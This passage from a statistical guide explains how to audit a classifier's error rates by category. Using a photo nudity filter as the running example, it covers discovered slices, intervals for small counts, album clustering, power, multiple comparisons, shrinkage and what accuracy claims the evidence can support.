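Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can turn clusters into correct descriptions. They showed 15 computer-science students groups of pictures in which a model had to detect an object such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from Domino, some from another method, PlaneSpot, and some were random collections of errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where the model did badly. Using a written labelling guide, the researchers found at least 15 matching pictures for 136 of these descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on matching pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that object.

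| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions of clusters that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a cluster matched the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all clusters from the two methods. Three students saw each cluster, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the clusters.

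A cluster can be misleading because the software favours errors when it chooses the members. The nudity filter wrongly flags 120 of 10,000 beach scenes. A cluster of those 120 and 30 similar pictures would have an error rate of 80%, and anyone who looked at it would label it "beach", although the error rate for all beach scenes is 1.2%. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore recommends gathering all the items that meet a written criterion before testing the hypothesis. This in effect gives the discovered category an inclusion rule like those in the table.

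Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *CB-SLICE* that some discovered groups are noise, and they rank groups by how consistent their errors are and how alike their members are. This ranking can help people decide which groups to inspect first, but Johnson and colleagues' findings suggest that it is a poor substitute for fresh data.

### Cutting until something fails

A vendor could fairly object that anyone who divides a test finely enough will find a category that fails. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested a language model on questions about long documents, using a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a document was unusually long. In the half of the data used for discovery, 20 of 34 properties appeared to change the error rate by at least 10 percentage points. They then shuffled the yes-or-no labels among the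 questions to see what differences chance alone would produce. Only one property stood out from the shuffled versions, and its difference fell from 36 points in the discovery half to 5 points in the other half.

Audits can limit false findings without decoys. In simulations based on one of the tests, with no real pattern to find, the decoy method reported at least one pattern in 8.5% of audits after the check on held-out data. A standard correction for the number of properties tried, followed by the same check, did so in 1.4%. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a similar standard procedure to look for misleading clues in text classifiers. It keeps a pattern only if the effect is large enough in one part of the data, remains statistically significant after the correction, and appears again in another part.

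Strict confirmation also rejects real weaknesses. Repantis and colleagues used samples of 115 to 160 questions, and at that size their method confirmed a true 15-point difference less than a tenth of the time. A pattern that fails confirmation in a small audit is unproven, and the auditor shouldn't report it as absent.

Labeling also takes a lot of time. For *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), experts defined 42 weak groups for models that locate objects in pictures. Matching the models' errors to these groups took annotators 1,500 hours, or about 36 hours per group, which is a good reason to keep the list of categories short. Software can search for likely bath photos before a person checks them, but it tends to return the most typical examples, so the auditor should also label a random sample to see what the search missed.

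The same study suggests that a short list can be better than a long one, as well as less work. Zhang and colleagues compared 102 written hypotheses, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person, with 3,666 combinations of automatic tags. A language model judged that 74% of the written hypotheses related to a group on the experts' list, compared with 36% of the tag combinations. The written hypotheses also covered more of that list (90% versus 71%). Software generated the written hypotheses too, partly from general knowledge of what makes a task hard. An auditor who lists benign look-alikes draws on the same kind of knowledge.

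### Reporting planned and discovered categories

The audit should report planned and discovered categories in separate tables. The first table includes every category on the dated list, even those where the filter did well, so that nobody can drop an inconvenient one. The second table gives each discovered category's inclusion rule, its error rates in the discovery and held-out halves, and the number of candidates the search considered.

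Suppose the nudity filter's audit finds a category, "babies on patterned blankets", with an error rate of 40% in the discovery half and 18% in the held-out half. The figure to quote is 18%, because the search selected the category partly for its high error rate in the discovery half. If the category matters to parents, it belongs on the planned list for the next audit, defined by the same rule and tested on photos from different families.

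## How many examples each category needs, and what may then be claimed

The number of photos an auditor needs in each category depends on the claim being tested. About a hundred photos of each kind are enough to show that a filter flags 12% of newborn photos and almost no landscapes. Showing that a filter almost never flags newborn photos takes thousands.

### When a test finds no errors

Suppose a filter flags none of *n* harmless newborn photos. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, a test of *n* independent photos will find no errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

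(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for any *n* above 30, to surgeons who claimed to have had no complications in keyhole operations. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out only complication rates above about 3%. The limit of 6 per million for Apple's test on adult images comes from the same rule.

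To show that a filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless newborn photos, an evaluator must test it on about 3,000 of them and find no errors. Each error increases the number of photos needed.

| Errors found | Upper 95% limit | Photos needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 7,800 |

Auditors should plan for more than 3,000 photos, because a filter with a true error rate of 0.01%, ten times better than the standard, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in that many. With 10,000 photos, the auditor can allow four errors, and the same filter will pass more than 99% of the time. A filter with a true error rate of 0.05% will still fail more than half the time, although it meets the standard.

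The 3/*n* rule gives a one-sided 95% limit, which puts the whole 5% allowance for missing the true error rate at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval splits that allowance between both ends, so its upper limit is about 3.7/*n* when the classifier makes no errors on *n* examples. Anyone reporting a limit should state which kind it is.

### Sampling each category separately

Medical pictures make up 0.5% of the harmless photos in the nudity filter's libraries, so an auditor who drew harmless photos at random would need about 600,000 to get 3,000 medical pictures. If the auditor instead drew 3,000 photos from each of five categories, 15,000 would be enough.

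At the category rates in the earlier table, the filter would flag about 650 of those 15,000 photos, or 4.3%. To recover its overall rate of 0.5%, the auditor weights each category's rate by its share of the libraries. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one sample to another, is

√( *w*₁²*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)/*n*₁ + … + *w*ₖ²*f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ)/*n*ₖ )

where *n*₁ to *n*ₖ are the numbers of photos tested in each category. Here it comes to 0.033 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 0.07 points either way. A random sample of 15,000 photos would have a margin of about 0.11 points and would contain only about 76 medical pictures. In this example, sampling by category gives a better estimate of the overall rate as well as of the category rates. It does so because it puts more photos into the categories where the filter's results vary most.

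The weights usually come from a smaller random sample of the libraries, which people sort into categories. An error in the weights carries over to the overall rate. If newborns made up 5% of harmless photos instead of 2.5%, and landscapes correspondingly less, the overall rate would be 0.8% instead of 0.5%.

There may also be too few examples available. The few hundred families in the example have only 500 harmless medical pictures between them. Even if the filter flagged none of these, the auditor could claim only that its error rate on such pictures is below 0.6%. To support a stronger claim, the auditor would have to recruit more families. Pictures from a dermatology textbook would be easier to get, but testing on them would measure the filter's error rate on textbook pictures rather than on families' own.

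### Intervals for small counts

When a test does find errors, the auditor should report an interval around the measured rate. The textbook formula, called the Wald interval, is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is now the measured rate. It works badly when errors are few. With no errors it runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved the filter perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this by moving the centre towards one half, as if the sample contained about two extra errors and two extra correct results. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial probabilities and contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, at the price of being slightly wider on average.

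| Harmless photos flagged | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 500 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 0.7% |
| 5 of 500 | 0.1% to 1.9% | 0.4% to 2.3% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| 2 of 40 | −1.8% to 11.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% | 0.6% to 16.9% |

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. For a classifier with a true recall of 95%, the Wald interval contained that value only 66% of the time with 20 test targets and 40% of the time with 10. With 10 targets, 60% of samples contain no misses, and the Wald interval then has zero width. The basic bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and recalculates the rate, did about as badly for the same reason. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals performed well even with 10 targets, as did Agresti-Coull,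 a simpler version of Wilson's. Anglin did not test rates as extreme as 0.1%. Clopper-Pearson is the safest choice for those because its guarantee holds for every rate.

The margin of error on recall depends on the number of targets in the test, however many harmless items it also contains. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall of 90% to within 5 points takes about 145 targets, and to within 2.5 points about 560. An auditor who wants the same margin for phone selfies and for drawings needs that many targets of each kind.

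Published tests often include far too few examples from each category. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) examined a model that reads heart scans. Its 95% interval for balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, was 21 points wide for white patients and between 67 and 100 points wide for the other groups. An interval 100 points wide covers every possible value, so it gives no information about the model's accuracy for that group.

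### Photos from the same album

All these formulas assume independent items, but errors can cluster within albums. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information by the design effect. If each album contributes *B* photos, it is approximately

1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1)

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in errors that lies between albums. It is 0 if errors ignore album boundaries, and 1 if the filter gets each album entirely right or entirely wrong. Dividing the number of photos by the design effect gives the effective number, which is the number of independent photos that would be equally informative.

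| 3,000 newborn photos, with *ρ* = 0.1 | Effective number | Upper limit after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 albums, 1 photo from each | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 albums, 10 photos from each | 1,580 | 0.2% |
| 30 albums, 100 photos from each | 275 | 1.1% |

The same number of photos can therefore support claims that differ by a factor of eleven. A test without errors gives no information about *ρ*, so the auditor must either use a value from a test that had errors or assume the worst and count each album as one photo. On that assumption, 30 albums without an error show only that the rate is below about 10%.

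Anglin simulated the same problem using several texts from each person. When 5 to 50 people contributed about 30 texts each, with a true rate of 90% and *ρ* near 0.11, intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. Using the effective number and adjusting for the small number of people brought this close to 95%. With 400 texts and *ρ* = 0.1, the margin of error was 4.3 points when each person contributed 10 texts and 9.3 points when each contributed 50. An auditor with a fixed labelling budget should therefore ask more families for fewer photos each.

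In Epoch AI's test of writing detectors, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 of 165 passages of fiction, five from each of 33 authors. If the passages were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-positive rate would be 6% to 15%. If the correlation *ρ* between results for the same author were 0.3, the 165 passages would give only as much information as 75 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 5% to 18%. Both intervals are above the detector's 1% false-positive rate on blogs and science.

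### Telling two categories apart

Comparing two categories usually takes more items than estimating either rate roughly. The calculation uses power, the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. For the customary 80% power, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the number of items needed in each category is about

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

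where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and the two numbers in brackets come from the 5% risk and the 80% power.

| True error rates | Items needed in each category |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

With 500 photos in each of two categories, an auditor would detect the difference between a 1% and a 2% error rate only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the auditor would report "no significant difference" even though one category has twice the error rate of the other.

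Many studies have too few cases in most of their groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared how well two kinds of medical prediction model performed across patient groups. Of the 156 groups for which it could calculate a minimum size, only 57 met that minimum.

### Differences that arise by chance

The opposite mistake is to take noise for a weakness. Suppose an audit covers twenty categories of 500 harmless photos, and the filter's true error rate is exactly 1% in every one. The expected number of false flags per category is 5. A single category has about a 6.7% chance of 9 or more, which is a measured rate of at least 1.8%. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is

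1 − (1 − 0.067)²⁰ ≈ 0.75

In a typical audit of this kind, the worst category would have an error rate of about 1.8% and the best about 0.2%. A reporter could truthfully write that the filter was wrong nine times as often on one kind of photo as on another, but the worst and best categories would very likely be different in a second audit.

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With twenty categories, a result counts only if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 0.25% of the time. If the rate in the rest of the test is 1%, a category of 500 photos needs 13 false flags (2.6%) to count as worse than the rest, compared with 10 without the correction. The Holm method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest of the twenty probabilities with 5%/20,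 the next smallest with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first probability that is above its threshold.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power, so each category needs more photos. With twenty comparisons between pairs of categories, the number needed to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate rises from 2,300 to about 4,400 per category. Comparing every category with every other would require even more, because twenty categories form 190 pairs. The auditor can instead compare each category with all the other photos combined. This takes only twenty comparisons, and about 1,800 photos per category are enough because the comparison group is so large.

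Bissoto and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of chest X-rays, with Wilson intervals and a Bonferroni correction. Sutariya and Petersen's *meval* (2025), a free software package for such analyses, uses Holm's method and a narrower comparison group. For women under 25, the comparison group would be men aged 25 or over, which leaves out younger men and older women. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results, since a correction for twenty comparisons is too weak if the analyst has already looked at hundreds.

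### Why raw gaps are too large

Chance also inflates summary figures, such as the gap between the best and worst categories. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups are biased upward. The reason is easiest to see for the variance:

expected variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average sampling variance

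The last term is always positive, so measured rates vary more than true rates on average. In the audit of twenty identical categories, the true rates do not vary, but the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. Suppose a real audit of the same size found a standard deviation of 0.60 points. Subtracting the sampling variance gives an estimated standard deviation of √(0.60² − 0.44²), or about 0.4 points, for the true rates.

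In one simulation, Lum and colleagues divided about 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 equal groups. All six measures they tried overestimated the true variation, and the overestimate grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. A vendor who tests a filter on forty small categories will therefore tend to report a larger gap than a competitor who divides the same number of photos into ten, even if the filters are equally uneven. The more thorough vendor is at a disadvantage unless both correct for this bias.

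Bootstrapping, the usual way to put an interval around such a measure, makes the problem worse because it adds a second layer of sampling noise to the one already in the data. In simulations with 100 groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance contained the true value in only 10% to 15% of trials when the groups' true performance differed, and in none when it was equal. A formula that subtracts both layers of noise raised these figures to between 93% and 99.7%.

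Lum and colleagues also tried their method on a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its recall appeared to vary clearly by race and by age when they used uncorrected intervals, but the corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, so the model may well treat the groups unequally in ways this test was too small to establish.

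### Pooling information across categories

Small categories produce noisy rates, and simply dropping them would hide the people they affect. Statisticians often use a compromise called shrinkage, which pulls each category's measured rate towards a common average, and pulls hardest where the data are thinnest. In one simple version,

pooled rate = (errors + *m* × average rate) / (*n* + *m*)

where *m* sets how strongly the average counts. Suppose the average is 1% and *m* is 500. A category with 2 false flags in 20 photos has a measured rate of 10% and a pooled rate of 1.3%. With 9 in 500, the measured rate of 1.8% becomes 1.4%.

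Experience in other fields supports the method. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) deals with clinical trials that report results for perhaps 10 to 30 groups of patients, where readers tend to make too much of the most extreme result. It cites simulations in which shrinkage substantially reduced the average error. For groups defined by several attributes at once, *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits one regression model to all the groups, so the estimate for older women also draws on data from other women and other older people. This was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's rate separately, especially for small groups. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*,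 a NIST report, favour explicit models of this general kind for AI tests because they can also estimate how difficult each test item is and where the variation comes from.

But pooling can hide the weakness an auditor is looking for. If the filter flags 60 of 500 newborn photos, the formula above lowers the measured error rate from 12% to 6.5%. A good method estimates *m* from the data and would choose a much smaller value when categories differ as widely as newborns and landscapes do, but not every method adapts well enough. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) tested two ways of estimating school results for small groups of students in each US state. One pulled every state towards a common pattern. When the groups truly differed from state to state, its 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time, and in some cases almost never. The newer method borrowed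 information mainly from similar states, and its intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

For a photo filter, it makes sense to pool look-alikes, such as baths and paddling pools, with each other but not with receipts. The report should give the raw counts next to the pooled rates, so readers can see how much of each figure comes from the model.

### What a gap between categories means

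A gap in error rates between categories can be far too large to be due to chance without meaning that the classifier handles one subject worse than another. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups when the groups contain different mixes of easy and hard cases, so more data and better training cannot remove such a gap.

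One remedy is a weighted comparison. The auditor picks a feature that might explain the gap, reweights the whole test so that this feature is as common as it is in the category, and checks how much of the gap remains. Suppose a fifth of the harmless photos in a test are dim. The filter wrongly flags 10% of the dim photos and 1% of the bright ones, which makes 2.8% overall. It flags 12% of the bath photos, four-fifths of which are dim. Reweighting the whole test to the bath photos' lighting gives

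0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

Lighting therefore accounts for 5.4 points of the 9.2-point gap between bath photos and the whole test. The other 3.8 points must come from something else, perhaps bare skin. Better handling of dim photos might remove more than half of the gap.

In Pfohl and colleagues' experiments with census data, individuals' recorded characteristics explained much of the difference between racial groups when a model predicted income, but less when a model predicted enrolment in public health insurance. The second result suggests that the same characteristics were associated with different outcomes in different groups, which reweighting those characteristics could not correct.

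The method has two weaknesses. It can't distinguish inherently hard cases from ones the developer neglected. If the filter fails on dim photos only because its training data contained none, the weighted comparison will still link the gap to lighting, and a careless vendor could use that as an excuse. The result also depends on which feature the auditor chooses. Reweighting by the amount of bare skin might explain away the whole gap for bath photos, even though confusing bare skin with pornography is the fault parents complain about. The weighted figure helps to find the cause of a gap, but families still experience the unweighted error rate of 12%.

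Accuracy also depends on how common targets are, so comparisons of it need particular care. A filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless photos and misses 10% of explicit ones is 99.4% accurate where 1% of photos are explicit, and about 94.8% accurate where half of them are. Sutariya and Petersen found this effect in a model that detects skin cancer. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, mainly because the disease was more common in some groups, but its AUC did not differ significantly. On chest X-rays, another model's false positive rate differed between racial groups although its AUC did not.

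Gaps can also appear or disappear because of how photos get their labels. Suppose two people label every photo and the auditor discards the ones they disagree on. They disagree on a fifth of the bath photos but almost none of the landscapes. If the filter flags 40% of the disputed bath photos and 5% of the others, its true rate on harmless bath photos is 12%, but the auditor will measure 5%. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect such selection from the selected data alone, without knowing how the selection worked. The auditor can fix this by having a third person settle the disputed cases and by reporting how many there were in each category.

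### What a writer may claim

An accuracy claim should cover only the kinds of material that were tested. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the agency's case against a company whose claim went further. Workado had advertised its AI-writing detector as more than 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. According to the complaint, the model's developers had trained or tuned it to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic AI text, it was right about 53% of the time. If that test contained only AI text, the figure is the detector's recall and does not measure how often it mislabeled human writing as AI-generated.

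The Commission approved the final order in August 2025, according to the law firm FKKS. The order forbids the company to make such claims without "competent and reliable evidence". The FTC says the evidence must show that a product is as accurate as the company claims. A 98% figure might have been defensible for academic essays, so at least part of the problem was the phrase "all types".

The table pairs common kinds of evidence with the strongest claim that each can support.

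| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| One overall rate from a mixed corpus | The rate on that mix, at that threshold |
| An overall rate and a category's share | An upper limit for the category, often a very loose one |
| No errors in *n* independent items from a category | The rate in that category is probably below 3/*n* |
| A separate sample from a category, with some errors | An estimate and an interval, for items like those in the sample |
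| The worst group that a search turned up | A suspicion to test on new items |
| The share of flags that reviewers confirmed | Precision on that platform, at that threshold |
| Two classifiers tested on one category at equal recall | Which has fewer false positives there, if the interval for the difference excludes zero |

A report on error rates should contain at least:

- the categories, with their inclusion rules and the date when the auditor chose them
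- the number of items and errors in each category, and the number of albums or authors they came from
- the threshold, with both error rates measured at that threshold
- an interval for every rate, and the method used to calculate it
- the worst category, next to the overall rate
- who labelled the items, and whether they could see the classifier's results.

Medical reporting guidelines have included most of this for years. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* describes STARD 2015, a 30-item guideline for studies of medical tests, which covers the source of the correct diagnosis, the cut-off, confidence intervals and missing data. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, propose a checklist for AI models that stand in for survey respondents. It usefully adds that groups with no data should stay in the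 table as gaps, and that the report should disclose who ran the test and any financial ties to the product. Several of these researchers disclose that they work for a company that sells these simulated respondents.

Here is a vague claim about an invented photo filter:

> "Our filter is 99.5% accurate, so families can trust it with all their photos."

A reader can't tell whether the figure covers false positives, misses or both, and "all their photos" extends it to every kind of picture. Suppose the vendor had tested 3,000 harmless photos in each of the five categories, three from each album, with *ρ* = 0.1, and 1,000 explicit photos from different sources. The vendor could then write:

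> "At the default setting, our filter wrongly flags about 0.5% of harmless photos (95% interval 0.4% to 0.6%), based on the mix of photos in the family libraries we studied. Among harmless photos, it does worst on those of newborns, flagging 360 of 3,000, or 12% (11% to 13%). It missed 100 of 1,000 explicit photos, or 10% (8% to 12%), including 30 of 50 drawings, or 60% (46% to 72%). We chose the categories before the test, and two people labelled each photo without seeing the filter's result. We did not test paintings or videos."
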